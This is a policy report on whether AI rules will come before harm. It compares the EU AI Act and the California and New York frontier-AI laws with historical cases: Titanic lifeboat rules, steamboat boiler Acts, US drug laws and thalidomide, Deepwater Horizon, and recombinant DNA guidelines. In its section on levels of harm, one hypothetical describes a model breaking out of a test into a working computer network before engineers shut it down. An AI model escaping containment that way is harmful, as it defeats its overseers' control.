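# Whether AI regulation will break the historical pattern of rules arriving after harm

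## What counts as a rule arriving before harm

Legislatures have often written safety laws for new technologies after a disaster, such as a ship sinking or a medicine poisoning the people who took it. Artificial intelligence may be an exception. The European Union, California and New York have enacted binding rules for advanced AI, although no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe. Whether those rules break the older pattern depends on how one defines "before" and "harm".

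The timing of rules matters because, until binding rules exist, a company that has trained a powerful model chooses when to release it, to whom, and with what safeguards. If the rules come only after a disaster, nobody outside the company can check that choice until the disaster has happened. Societies have accepted this for many technologies, on the reasoning that a rule made after the first disaster will prevent a repeat. That reasoning looks weaker if the first disaster could be very large or irreversible, which is what many people fear from AI.

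A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Lawmakers usually identify these models by the computing power used to train them, because a number is easier to write into a statute than a description of a capability. Deployment means putting a model into use by opening it to the public through a website or an app, selling access to other companies, or publishing its weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download. A developer cannot recall weights once people have copied them. Some risk can also arise before deployment, because a developer can run a model inside its own company before releasing it.

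Under liability law, a person injured by an AI system can sue, and a court can order the developer to pay. The prospect of paying gives a company some reason to take care in advance, but a company cannot pay more than it owns, the injured person has to show what caused the injury, and damages do not undo a mass death. Other laws impose duties that bind the developer whether or not anyone has been harmed. A light duty might require the developer to publish a safety framework, which describes how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. Approval regulation is heavier, since nobody may sell a product until a regulator has agreed that it is safe enough. This report asks whether duties like these will arrive before harm, and it does not count ordinary liability law as an early AI rule because that law is much older than AI.

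*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, as scaling its obligations to the level of risk. The Act also adds duties for the makers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, place safety and reporting duties on the largest developers of frontier models.

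### Four dates, and the Titanic

A pre-harm rule is a binding rule that lawmakers enact before the harm it targets has occurred, and a post-harm rule is one they enact in response to that harm. Four dates help to classify a rule and to judge whether the classification means much: the first credible warning, the first serious harm, enactment, and the day an authority can begin enforcing the rule. The gap between warning and enactment is the time lawmakers had but did not use. The gap between enactment and enforcement is easy to overlook because the public tends to stop paying attention once a rule is signed.

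The standard example of a rule that came too late is the requirement, adopted after the Titanic sank, that passenger ships carry enough lifeboat space for everyone on board. The dates for that rule are as follows.

| | British rules | International convention |
|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | 1886 | 1886 |
| First serious harm | 1904 or 1912 | 1904 or 1912 |
| Enactment | 17 January 1913 | 20 January 1914 (signature) |
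| Enforceable | 1 March 1913 | 1 July 1915 on paper, never in full |

In March 1886, a generation before the Titanic sank, the Board of Trade, the British department that regulated merchant shipping, asked three of its senior officers to look into ships' boats and life-saving gear. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry later set out their findings in *Board of Trade's Administration*. The law required boat room for 216 people at most, so a steamer carrying 1,000 passengers and 200 crew needed places for fewer than one in five of them. The officers wanted to double the boats and to induce owners to add enough rafts and collapsible boats for everybody else. They recommended this even though they noted the trade's "remarkable immunity from loss of life". In 1887 a House of Commons committee took up the subject and wanted the law to compel passenger ships to carry whatever boats and gear would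 best protect everyone on board in moderate weather.

Parliament passed an Act in 1888, and from June 1894 a table set the minimum number of lifeboats by a ship's tonnage. Its top category, "10,000 and upwards", required sixteen boats however large the ship was. That seemed enough when the largest emigrant steamer afloat, the Lucania, measured 12,952 tons, but the Titanic measured 46,328. Including the extra boats or rafts that emigrant ships had to carry, the rules required the Titanic to have room for 962 people. Its owners provided room for 1,178, but the ship had 2,201 people aboard when it sank and could lawfully have carried 3,547.

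For eighteen years nobody extended the lifeboat table. Sir Alfred Chalmers, the Board's nautical adviser from 1896 to 1911, explained why to the inquiry, and most of his reasons would fit in an argument about AI. He thought a government department should not impose rules on the trade "as long as the record was a clean one". He argued that ships were getting stronger as they got bigger, that a crew could launch only about sixteen boats quickly, that agreed routes kept ships away from ice and fog, and that wireless telegraphy had arrived. More boats would also mean carrying men across the ocean with nothing else to do. Lastly, he said owners were already exceeding the legal scale voluntarily, so the state should hold back. Lord Mersey, who led the inquiry, saw "much force" in these reasons but found that they did not justify the delay. He took the fact that some owners carried more boats than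 the law required as evidence that they thought the requirement too low.

A revision was under way before the disaster. Members of Parliament asked about lifeboats in November 1910 and again in February 1911, when Sydney Buxton, the minister responsible, confirmed that the rules dated from 1894, according to Hansard (1911), the record of parliamentary debates. The Board then collected proposals from its own officers and sent the question to an advisory committee, which reported on 4 July 1911. After the sinking, Major Archer-Shee charged in the Commons that the Board had left this advice unused for ten and a half months (Hansard, 1912). The Board's reply to the committee is dated 16 April 1912, the day after the ship sank, but the inquiry found in its *Report of Life-Saving Appliances Subcommittee* that the sinking had not prompted the reply.

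The rule that nearly arrived in time was a weak one. By Archer-Shee's figures, the committee wanted to raise the boat and raft space on the largest ships from about 9,600 cubic feet to 14,300, which is room for 1,430 people at the inquiry's conversion of ten cubic feet each. The Titanic would have had about 250 more places and still been about 770 short. The Board's principal ship surveyor had drafted a much stricter scale, with space for everyone who was on board that night, but he also proposed a discount for ships with good watertight compartments, which would have reduced the number of places to 1,750.

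The date of the first serious harm depends on which disaster is counted. The Titanic sank on 15 April 1912, killing more than 1,500 people (Trade Only Today, 2014). But the Danish steamer Norge had hit Rockall, in the North Atlantic, on 28 June 1904 while carrying emigrants to New York. More than 600 of the 765 people on board died, and the Norge also had too few lifeboats, according to Outer Hebrides Heritage's *The Norge disaster*. Chalmers was in his post at the time, and the British table did not change. Britain changed its rules eight and a half years after the Norge disaster and nine months after the Titanic sank. The political scientist Thomas Birkland uses the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible harm that draws public and political attention to a problem. The Titanic was plainly a focusing event, but the Norge seems not to have been one, at least in Britain.

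After April 1912 the British government moved quickly. Buxton told the Commons that it had made revised rules on 17 January 1913 and that they would take effect on 1 March (Hansard, 1913). By the end of March he had reported that every foreign-going passenger steamer under the rules had to carry boats for everyone on board (Hansard, 1913). The rules covered British vessels, and he was relying on negotiation for the rest. Delegates from thirteen countries met in London that November, and on 20 January 1914 they signed the first Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, which required lifeboats and lifejackets for everyone and set up an ice patrol. Only five of the thirteen countries ratified it, according to the National Archives' *The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS)*.

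Sources disagree on when the Convention took effect. The treaty record in UK Parliament's *Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* gives 1 July 1915. The British Act implementing the treaty was due to start on the same date, but with Europe at war, the government postponed it on 2 June 1915 to the following January, as Hansard (1915) shows. The government could postpone the Act for no more than a year at a time, and it did so repeatedly. An order in The London Gazette (1923) moved the date to 1 January 1924. Marine Review's *International Conference of 1929 Agrees on All Measures to Increase Safety* (1929) reported that no country had brought the Convention fully into force, though individual countries had applied parts of it, and The Spectator's *Safety at Sea* (1929) agreed. The treaty probably became formally binding in 1915 among the countries that had ratified it, while the law that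 would have let British officials enforce it never started on time. A speaker in Hansard (1949) blamed the war, which explains the 1915 postponement but hardly explains an order made four and a half years after the armistice. Governments wrote a replacement in 1929, which entered into force on 1 January 1933, more than twenty years after the Titanic sank, according to the date in New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea with Annexed Regulations*.

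### Three levels of harm

As with the Norge, "the harm" is rarely one thing, and this difficulty is worse for AI. Harm from AI can be separated into three levels. Limited harm falls on individuals, as when a fraudster clones a voice and empties someone's bank account, or a chatbot gives a sick person dangerous advice. A warning incident shows that a danger is real but does little damage compared with what people fear. For example, a model might break out of a test and into a working computer network, and engineers might shut it down before it does much damage. Large-scale harm means many deaths, or damage that a society cannot easily repair.

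The line between a warning and the harm itself is a matter of judgment. The sinking of the Norge killed six hundred people, a disaster by any ordinary standard, but an official thinking about liners licensed for 3,500 people could also see it as a warning.

A rule can follow limited harm and still precede large-scale harm. AI has already hurt individuals but has not caused a catastrophe, so a critic can call any AI statute late while a supporter calls the same statute early. They may both be right, because they are talking about different harms. Judging whether a rule came before harm therefore requires identifying which harm each provision targets, and a single statute may well contain provisions with different targets. A law that legislators pass after a warning incident still counts as arriving before the catastrophe, but it is weaker evidence of foresight than a law they pass on argument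 alone, because they needed the incident to prompt them.

### Three tests

The dates and levels can be boiled down to three tests for any AI law.

1. Did lawmakers enact the rule before the harm it targets?
2. Does it require something that would lower the risk before deployment?
3. Can an authority enforce it in time to matter?

A rule's content and enforcement matter as well as its timing. The lifeboat table of 1894 was in force ten years before the Norge sank and nearly eighteen before the Titanic did, and officials could enforce it. But its requirements had become inadequate because ships had outgrown the largest size it listed, and a liner could comply fully with lifeboat places for fewer than half of the people on board. An AI law that identifies dangerous models by a fixed amount of computing power could become outdated in much the same way. The British rules of 1913 were adequate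 and quickly enforced, but they took effect after the Titanic sank. The Convention's content was also adequate, but it came late and then went largely unenforced.

If an early rule prevents a harm, nobody can easily show that the harm would have happened without it. A successful early rule can therefore look the same as an unnecessary one.

Experts often dispute whether a requirement would lower the risk, and they did so even for lifeboats. In the 1912 debate Lord Charles Beresford, an admiral who had chaired the Commons committee of 1887, warned the House not to "overdo the boats". He argued that a crew could not lower a full boat seventy feet down the side of a rolling liner, and that it would be better to build ships that stayed afloat longer. The surveyor who proposed a discount for watertight compartments had held a similar view but gave it up after the sinking. The uncertainty is greater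 with AI. A developer required to publish a safety framework might write one without changing what it does before release.

How soon enforcement must begin depends on how fast the technology changes. Passenger liners took about eighteen years to grow from the Lucania to the Titanic, and the Board of Trade still failed to keep up. AI developers release new frontier models within months of one another, so a two-year gap between a law's signing and its first possible penalty can span several generations of models. Delay does further harm if, as Carvão and colleagues summarize the Collingridge dilemma, a technology becomes expensive to change by the time its effects are clear.

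## Case histories and statistical tests of rules made after disasters

In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, Carpenter and Sin (2007) called the idea that safety laws follow tragedies a "commonplace assertion" among scholars of regulation, but thought hardly anyone had tested it. The best-known histories mostly fit the idea, but they also include weak laws, long delays, and a law that followed one disaster and then prevented another.

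### Steamboat boilers

American steamboats began blowing up in 1816. After the Aetna exploded in New York harbor in 1824, killing thirteen people, a bill reached the House of Representatives but did not pass. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) reports that the House asked the Treasury to investigate after the Helen McGregor exploded near Memphis in 1830, killing about sixty. The Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, to find out why boilers burst. The institute blew up test boilers in a quarry and showed that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure, which few people had believed.

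In 1836 the Institute offered Congress a draft bill of twenty sections. It would have required inspectors to fill each boiler with water and test it at three times its normal working pressure, and builders to use certain metals at a minimum thickness. According to *Administration and "The Democracy"* (Mashaw, 2008), a legal history of American government in the period, France had applied technical rules of this kind since 1823, and Americans knew about them. President Jackson had also asked for a steamboat law in 1833, but Congress passed neither the Institute's bill nor a law of its own in response to his request.

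The Senate passed a bill early in 1838, at President Van Buren's urging. On 25 April, all four boilers of the Moselle burst at once just after it left the dock at Cincinnati. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) recounts that about 150 of the 260 to 280 passengers died or went missing. A few weeks later, a burst boiler sank the Pulaski off the Atlantic coast. The nation "must shake off its apathy about steam navigation", according to a contemporary account that Brockmann reproduces. The House acted, and the law took effect that year.

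The U.S. Congress's *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* (1838) was a poor law. A steamboat's owner applied to a federal judge, who appointed an inspector, and the owner paid the inspector five dollars to examine the boilers. The inspector had to state whether he thought they were "sound and fit for use", but the Act did not define the phrase. Congress left out almost everything the Franklin Institute had recommended and relied instead on punishment after accidents. A crew member whose negligence killed someone was guilty of manslaughter, and in a lawsuit a boiler explosion itself counted as evidence of negligence.

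Inspectors competed for fees, so owners could choose the least strict. Juries would not convict engineers of manslaughter for carelessness. By Mashaw's account, federal prosecutors brought eighteen cases in the Act's first ten years and won nine convictions, and the authorities later cancelled some or all of the penalty in six of those nine. Two of the Act's few specific commands may have made matters worse. It required crews to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, which could apparently set off an explosion in some conditions. It also required iron rods or chains in place of rudder ropes, which made boats so hard to steer that Congress dropped the requirement in 1843.

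Boats kept exploding for fourteen years before Congress acted again. In the last eight months of that period, seven explosions killed more than 700 people, according to the reference article *Steamboat Act of 1852*. That figure is hard to reconcile with the data that Langlois and colleagues use, which imply about 240 deaths from explosions on the western rivers in all of 1852. The higher figure may include deaths on other waters or rely on newspaper counts. On 28 July 1852, the Henry Clay was lost with at least seventy lives. It had been racing another steamer down the Hudson with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats. The new Act followed thirty-three days later.

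The 1852 Act had forty-three sections of boiler law, too many to write in thirty-three days. Its technical provisions came largely from the Franklin Institute's draft of 1836, and a Senate committee had recommended many of them in 1840. The Act required a yearly test at one and a half times working pressure, half the margin the Institute had wanted. It also limited working pressure to 110 pounds per square inch and required engineers and pilots to have licences. Salaried inspectors replaced those paid by fees, and a board of nine supervising inspectors could write further rules. Mashaw thinks these administrative arrangements mattered more than the technical requirements. Some owners whose boats the law did not cover even asked for inspections.

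Deaths fell after the Act, but it is harder to say how much of the drop the law caused. The inspectors compared 1,571 deaths in the five years before the Act with 315 on the western rivers in the five years after. The earlier figure came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s counted nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. Even if the earlier figure is halved, deaths still fell by more than half.

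Langlois and colleagues tried to separate the law's effect from other changes. They calculated explosions and deaths on the western rivers per mile travelled by passengers and crew for each year from 1825 to 1860. They then used regression, a statistical method for estimating how one thing varies with several others at once, to relate these rates to the passage of time, the age of the fleet, how crowded the boats were, and whether a law was in force. The 1838 Act had no measurable effect. The 1852 Act had a clear one, although travel had been getting safer per mile since the 1820s, before any federal law. They estimated that if the earlier trend had continued, there would have been 0.0095 explosions per million person-miles in 1853, compared with the actual rate of 0.0022. By 1860 the projected rate had fallen to 0.0037 and the actual rate was again 0.0022, which suggests that the law sped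 up an improvement already under way.

Thirty-six yearly observations are weak evidence, and boats were also adopting better gauges and pumps around 1850, which may also explain some of the improvement. But tests of whether the improvement began in 1848 or 1850 found no sign that it did, which is some evidence that the law helped.

The 1852 system had no central office, and enforcement varied from place to place. On 27 April 1865 the Sultana exploded near Memphis with more than 2,400 people aboard, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prison camps. Over 1,700 died. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, the man who had patched its boiler at Vicksburg said the captain was in too much of a hurry for proper repairs. Congress did not create a central Steamboat Inspection Service until 28 February 1871, nearly six years later. The Henry Clay disaster had killed about a twentieth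 as many people, and a law passed a month later. The number of deaths evidently does not determine how quickly lawmakers respond, as the Norge case also showed. The Sultana exploded in the same month that the Civil War ended and President Lincoln was murdered, so newspapers had other major news to cover.

*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* uses this history to criticise S.B. 1047, a California bill on frontier AI that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill left technical details for a state agency and a new board to settle, and the article likens this to the vague inspections of 1838. The comparison is only partly fair, because the 1838 Act left the details to individual inspectors whom the owners paid. The 1852 Act also left much open, but it had an expert board settle the details, which seems to have worked much better.

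### Medicines

A 1906 US law regulated what the makers of medicines claimed about them but did not require proof that a medicine was safe. By 1933 a replacement bill was before Congress, and Food and Drug Administration (FDA) officials had assembled an exhibition of harmful but legal products, including an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman and a radium tonic that killed slowly. A reporter called the exhibition "The American Chamber of Horrors". The bill still stayed in Congress for five years, according to *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's official history.

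In 1937 a Tennessee company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, that children could swallow easily. The company had dissolved the drug in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze without testing the result. The product, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed 71 adults and 34 children that autumn, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938.

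The deaths sped up the bill and also led Congress to rewrite its provisions on drugs, so that a manufacturer now had to satisfy the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. This was a weak form of approval regulation. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* explains that the agency had sixty days to reject an application, and if it did nothing, the company could sell the drug.

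In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on the market in dozens of countries. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist who had just joined and had reviewed only one application before. She later wrote that her supervisors had picked it as "a very easy one" (quoted in WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, 2026). Kelsey thought the safety evidence was inadequate and refused to approve the drug, even after Merrell sent more material and put pressure on her. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, which turned out to have affected thousands of babies. Merrell withdrew its application, and the drug never went on sale in the United States, according to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*.

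The 1938 Act therefore came after the harm from untested solvents but before the danger from thalidomide. Congress had created a general power to keep a drug off the market until someone had shown it to be safe, and that power also worked against a danger nobody had identified in 1938. It only narrowly succeeded. Under the same law, thalidomide would have reached American pharmacies if the reviewer had been less stubborn or had let the sixty days run out.

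The next law also began as an earlier proposal. Senator Estes Kefauver had begun hearings on the drug industry in 1959, largely out of concern about prices. In 1961 he introduced a bill that, among other things, gave the FDA more control over how companies tested drugs. The industry and the American Medical Association opposed it, and at first the White House did not support it either. In July 1962 the Washington Post published the story of Kelsey and thalidomide. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments became law on 10 October, less than three months later.

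The amendments required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, as Global Health NOW describes. The effectiveness requirement would have done little against thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. The tighter control over testing addressed the problem more directly. Thalidomide gave Kefauver's bill the public support it had lacked, but much of the final law addressed concerns he already held when almost no Americans had heard of the drug.

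The 1962 law followed a disaster if harm is counted worldwide, but for the United States thalidomide was closer to a warning incident, since an existing rule had kept the drug off the market and most of the harm had happened abroad. Lawmakers can evidently learn from another country's disaster, at least when newspaper coverage makes it easy to imagine the same thing happening at home.

### Deepwater Horizon

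On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed eleven workers. Oil poured from the well for almost three months, and the accident was highly visible because viewers could watch the leak live for much of that time.

The government's quickest response was to reorganise the regulator. The Minerals Management Service had both collected money from oil companies and policed their safety, which was a conflict of interest. In May 2010 the Interior Secretary ordered its break-up, which did not need a vote in Congress, and by October 2011 a separate bureau was responsible for offshore safety.

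The detailed rules took much longer. Interior issued some new drilling requirements within months but did not issue its main rule on well control until April 2016. That rule covers the equipment and procedures for keeping oil and gas from bursting out of a well. In 2019, under a new administration, the department loosened several parts of the rule.

After the Deepwater Horizon spill, Congress changed very little about how companies drill. The House passed a reform bill in July 2010, but the Senate did not take it up. The main statute to come out of the spill, the RESTORE Act of 2012, sent most of the civil fines to the Gulf states for restoration and economic recovery, which helped the coast but did not make drilling safer. In a 2014 conference presentation, *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, the historian Edward Balleisen listed the spill, with a question mark, as a possible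 case of "limited/cosmetic change". That seems a little harsh given the well-control rule of 2016, but less so given that regulators loosened the rule three years later.

### Proposals that were already waiting

In most of these cases, somebody had drafted a proposal well before the disaster that preceded the law. This was also true of the Exxon Valdez, a tanker that hit a reef in Alaska on 24 March 1989 and spilled more than ten million gallons of oil. The House and Senate had been deadlocked over a national oil-spill liability law since 1975, and some of the bill's frustrated supporters had predicted that only a catastrophic spill would break the deadlock. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 made shipping companies liable for cleaning up their spills. It also phased in double hulls for tankers, as AI Impacts notes in *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023).

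| Law | Proposal already in hand | Event before passage | Enactment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat Act of 1838 | Bills from 1824 onwards | Moselle, 25 April 1838 | 7 July 1838 |
| Steamboat Act of 1852 | Franklin Institute draft, 1836 | Henry Clay, 28 July 1852 | 30 August 1852 |
| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Bill before Congress since 1933 | Elixir Sulfanilamide, autumn 1937 | 25 June 1938 |
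| Kefauver-Harris Amendments | Kefauver's bill, 1961 | News of thalidomide, July 1962 | 10 October 1962 |
| Oil Pollution Act | Bills since 1975 | Exxon Valdez, 24 March 1989 | August 1990 |

The usual explanation is that people who know an industry notice a danger and draft a remedy, but the companies that would have to pay for it oppose it. These companies are organised and follow the issue closely, while the public does not, so the bill stalls in committee. Then a focusing event, such as a disaster, makes the danger vivid to millions of people at once. Blocking the bill becomes risky for politicians who previously had no incentive to pass it. They need a measure quickly, so they take one that already exists.

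This would explain why the laws came so soon after the events, and why some of them fitted the events badly. It also suggests that "learning from disaster" can mean finding a reason to use existing knowledge. The Franklin Institute knew how to test a boiler in 1836. The explosions of 1852 taught engineers nothing essential, but they gave Congress a reason to act on what engineers already knew.

This explanation has two problems. First, legislatures have so many pending bills that a historian can find a relevant one after almost any accident. Finding one means more if laws follow disasters more often when a proposal was waiting than when none was, and a handful of successful cases cannot show that. Second, some waiting proposals did not pass after a disaster. Steamboat inspectors had been asking Congress to amend their law since the 1850s, but Congress did not pass a new one until six years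 after the worst explosion in American history.

The other difficulty is that a law may follow an accident by coincidence. The rates that Langlois and colleagues report work out to about fourteen explosions on the western rivers in 1838, sixteen in 1852, and at least five in every year between. A steamboat law passed in any of those years would almost certainly have come shortly after an explosion. In 1850 explosions there killed about 250 people, slightly more than in 1852, yet Congress passed no steamboat Act that year. According to people who were there, the Moselle explosion did influence the House. But when accidents are frequent, the fact that a law followed one is weak evidence that the accident caused it. Coincidence is much less likely with rare events, such as a mass poisoning by a single medicine, so the 1938 law is better evidence.

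Steamboat owners made a related complaint to Congress in 1840, saying that their boats were getting steadily safer and that sailing ships lost far more lives. Later statistics support at least the first claim. Legislators responded more to what the historian Louis Hunter, quoted by Langlois and colleagues, called "the shock of individual disasters" than to any calculation of the total risk. Legislators who respond this way can regulate a danger that is already shrinking, or ignore a growing one until a disaster happens.

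### Studies of many disasters

Political scientists and economists have tried to look beyond single cases. In the best-known attempt, *After Disaster*, Birkland (1997) compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He sorted witnesses' statements to congressional committees into categories and counted them to see whether the subject and tone of the discussion changed after an event.

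Birkland found that the type of disaster made a large difference. The Exxon Valdez spill produced pictures of oil-soaked animals and an obvious culprit, and it ended what he calls a fourteen-year logjam. The 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had less concrete results, partly because its effects were intangible and the two sides in the argument over nuclear power had already taken positions. Reactors had also needed federal licences long before the accident, so a new law had less of a gap to fill. AI Impacts describes the physical harm as too small to measure and notes that safety rules were already tightening, a trend the accident reinforced.

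In a later article, *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Birkland concluded that most focusing events change which issues dominate discussion in their field. Interest groups then try either to widen the argument or to contain it, and the outcome depends partly on how well they are organised. An event therefore gives people who want change an advantage, but they may not be able to use it. This seems to fit Deepwater Horizon, when the public was plainly paying attention but statutes barely changed.

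Birkland's method is good at detecting attention but less useful for showing whether attention changes votes, which the economist Matthew Kahn tested in 2007. He took five disasters that had received enormous coverage: the toxic waste at Love Canal in New York State, Three Mile Island, the gas leak at Bhopal in India, the Chernobyl reactor accident, and the Exxon Valdez. He examined how members of the House of Representatives voted on 380 environmental measures between 1973 and 2002, 15 of which were connected with one of the disasters. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental lobby group, had identified the "pro-environment" side of each vote.

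Kahn could not simply compare votes before and after, because Congress changes its members and its mood. He compared each representative with himself or herself. In simplified form, his equation was

probability of a pro-environment vote = representative + year + *B* × (disaster-related vote) + other factors.

The first term accounts for some members always voting greener than others, and the second for years in which all members vote greener than usual. *B* measures how much more likely the same member was to vote for the environment on a disaster-related measure than on other environmental measures in the same year. If disasters lead legislators to support environmental measures they would otherwise oppose, *B* should be positive.

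Representatives were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the pro-environment side on measures connected with a disaster. They were also 2.1 points more likely to miss the vote, compared with a usual absence rate of 9.8%. Perhaps some wanted neither to support the bill nor to be seen opposing it.

Kahn's explanation is that after a disaster, committed environmentalists saw their chance and proposed stronger bills than usual. Sponsors of the disaster-related bills had voted pro-environment 72.7% of the time over their careers, compared with 56.9% for sponsors of other bills. When he allowed for this difference, using votes up to 1998, the negative effect shrank from 3.3 points to 0.7 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. On this reading, disasters changed the proposals but left the average member's views about the same.

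The effect also varied widely around the average. Members were 15.1 points more likely to vote pro-environment on Love Canal measures and 27 points less likely on those connected with Chernobyl. Two House votes allow a nearly direct comparison. In 1975, before either nuclear accident, the House voted on whether to raise the limit on what the nuclear industry would have to pay after an accident, and in 1987, after both, it voted on a similar question. Of the 129 representatives who voted both times, 25 supported raising the limit in 1975 and opposed it in 1987, while only five moved the other way. The two bills were not identical, but the votes show little sign that Chernobyl frightened Congress into being stricter. After disasters, members who took little money from corporations became more likely to vote for the environment, and those who took a lot became less likely.

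Kahn's estimate for the Exxon Valdez is among the most negative, but it doesn't contradict Birkland's finding, because the two measured different stages of lawmaking. The House held eight votes on the oil-spill bill in a single day, most of them close, and then passed it by 375 to 5. Almost every member wanted to be on record for *some* law, but they fought over amendments that would have made it stricter or weaker, and on those they voted much as their politics and donors would suggest. The spill got the bill to the floor after fourteen years, as Birkland observed, but did not settle how strong the bill would be.

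Kahn also counted news stories and hearings, and the counts show how short the opportunity is. Coverage of the disasters in the New York Times fell to about nothing within three years. Three Mile Island came up in hearings 52 times in the Congress that sat during and just after the accident, and eight years later it came up three times. Balleisen observes that a regulatory response often takes a decade or more, because investigators must work out what went wrong and officials must write workable rules. Much of the detail is therefore written after the public has stopped watching, while the affected companies are still involved. This may partly explain why a well-control rule that took six years to write was loosened three years later with little fuss.

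*Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) examines what kinds of response governments choose, using ten case studies of offshore oil accidents, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan. The responses ranged from cosmetic measures that covered up inaction, through transparency requirements and reorganised agencies, to tighter standards. Balleisen's earlier presentation listed conditions that seemed to favour significant change. They included reforms that the government had already worked on before opponents blocked them, severe harm with clear villains and victims, and a public that thinks "this could happen to us". Repeated events also help, because each one adds pressure and gives officials another chance to refine the remedy. The steamboat laws fit that last condition well. These conclusions come from comparing cases, and nobody has yet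 shown how much each condition matters.

### What a sample of disasters leaves out

The claim that rules arrive after harm can mean that when a disaster happens, a rule usually follows, or that when a government makes a rule, a disaster has usually come first. Either could be true without the other. The second matters more for AI because it bears on whether a legislature is likely to act without a catastrophe.

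None of these studies can estimate how often rules are made before a disaster. Birkland and Kahn both began with disasters and looked at what happened next, so their results could not include early rules that no disaster had prompted. Kahn also chose his five events because they were famous. He mentions a 1986 chemical spill at Basel that killed huge numbers of fish in the Rhine but got little coverage in comparison. If he had included a hundred events like that, the typical political effect of a disaster might have looked very small.

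*Policy Shock* is even more selective. In its closing chapter, *Recalibrating risk* (2017), Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues explain that they studied crises that were typically followed by some regulatory change, because they wanted to know how that change came about. Their cases therefore can't show how often crises lead to regulation. They suggest that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may be crises that produced no significant regulatory change.

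To measure the pattern properly, a researcher would have to start with a list of dangerous technologies chosen without regard to how they turned out, then record the dates of any warnings, harm and enactment of rules for each. Even that list might leave out technologies that early rules had made safe.

Balleisen and colleagues give the Acid Rain Program as an example of a rule made without a preceding crisis. Congress created it in the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, and the same Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act within months of those amendments. A study that began with disasters would have found the Oil Pollution Act but not the Acid Rain Program.

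## Cases in which rules came before the harm

Acid rain had been falling for years when Congress created the Acid Rain Program, although Congress did not wait for a disaster. Better counterexamples are rules that lawmakers or officials made before the harm they feared, or at least before most of it. The table gives dates for four such rules and for one partial case, the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

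| | First credible warning | First serious harm | Enactment | Enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA research (US) | June 1971 | None known | February 1975 (interim), July 1976 (full) | At once, in federally funded laboratories |
| Civil nuclear power (US) | 1896, for radiation | 1979 or 1986 | August 1954 | 1956 |
| Embryo research (Britain) | About 1978 | None of the kind feared | November 1990 | August 1991 |
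| Blinding laser weapons | 1986 | No confirmed use in war | October 1995 | July 1998, in states that had joined |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | 1974 | 1985, to the ozone layer | September 1987 | January 1989 |

### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist in New York State, heard about the plan from one of Berg's students and telephoned Berg on 28 June to object. He worried that the hybrid might end up in *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Berg put off that part of the experiment. Donald Fredrickson ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder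 of medical research, when it wrote its rules on recombinant DNA.

By 1973 a newly discovered enzyme had made splicing much easier, and scientists at a conference that June voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy turned to Berg, whose committee asked researchers everywhere in July 1974 to hold off on two kinds of experiment: those that might give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and those that spliced in DNA from animal viruses. Many scientists disliked the request, but all of them observed it, according to *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995).

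About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to resume recombinant DNA experiments. They argued for three days about which experiments were dangerous. On the third evening a panel of lawyers described what might happen in court if somebody fell ill, and one suggested that the Secretary of Labor could gain authority over their laboratories. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists determined to agree on safety rules themselves. The organisers spent the night writing a statement, and the next day only four or five people voted against it. A day later a new NIH committee adopted it as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

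The full guidelines of July 1976 matched each type of experiment to a level of precaution. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, physical containment ranged from ordinary good practice (P1) to airlocks and an exit shower (P4). Some experiments also required biological containment, which meant using bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

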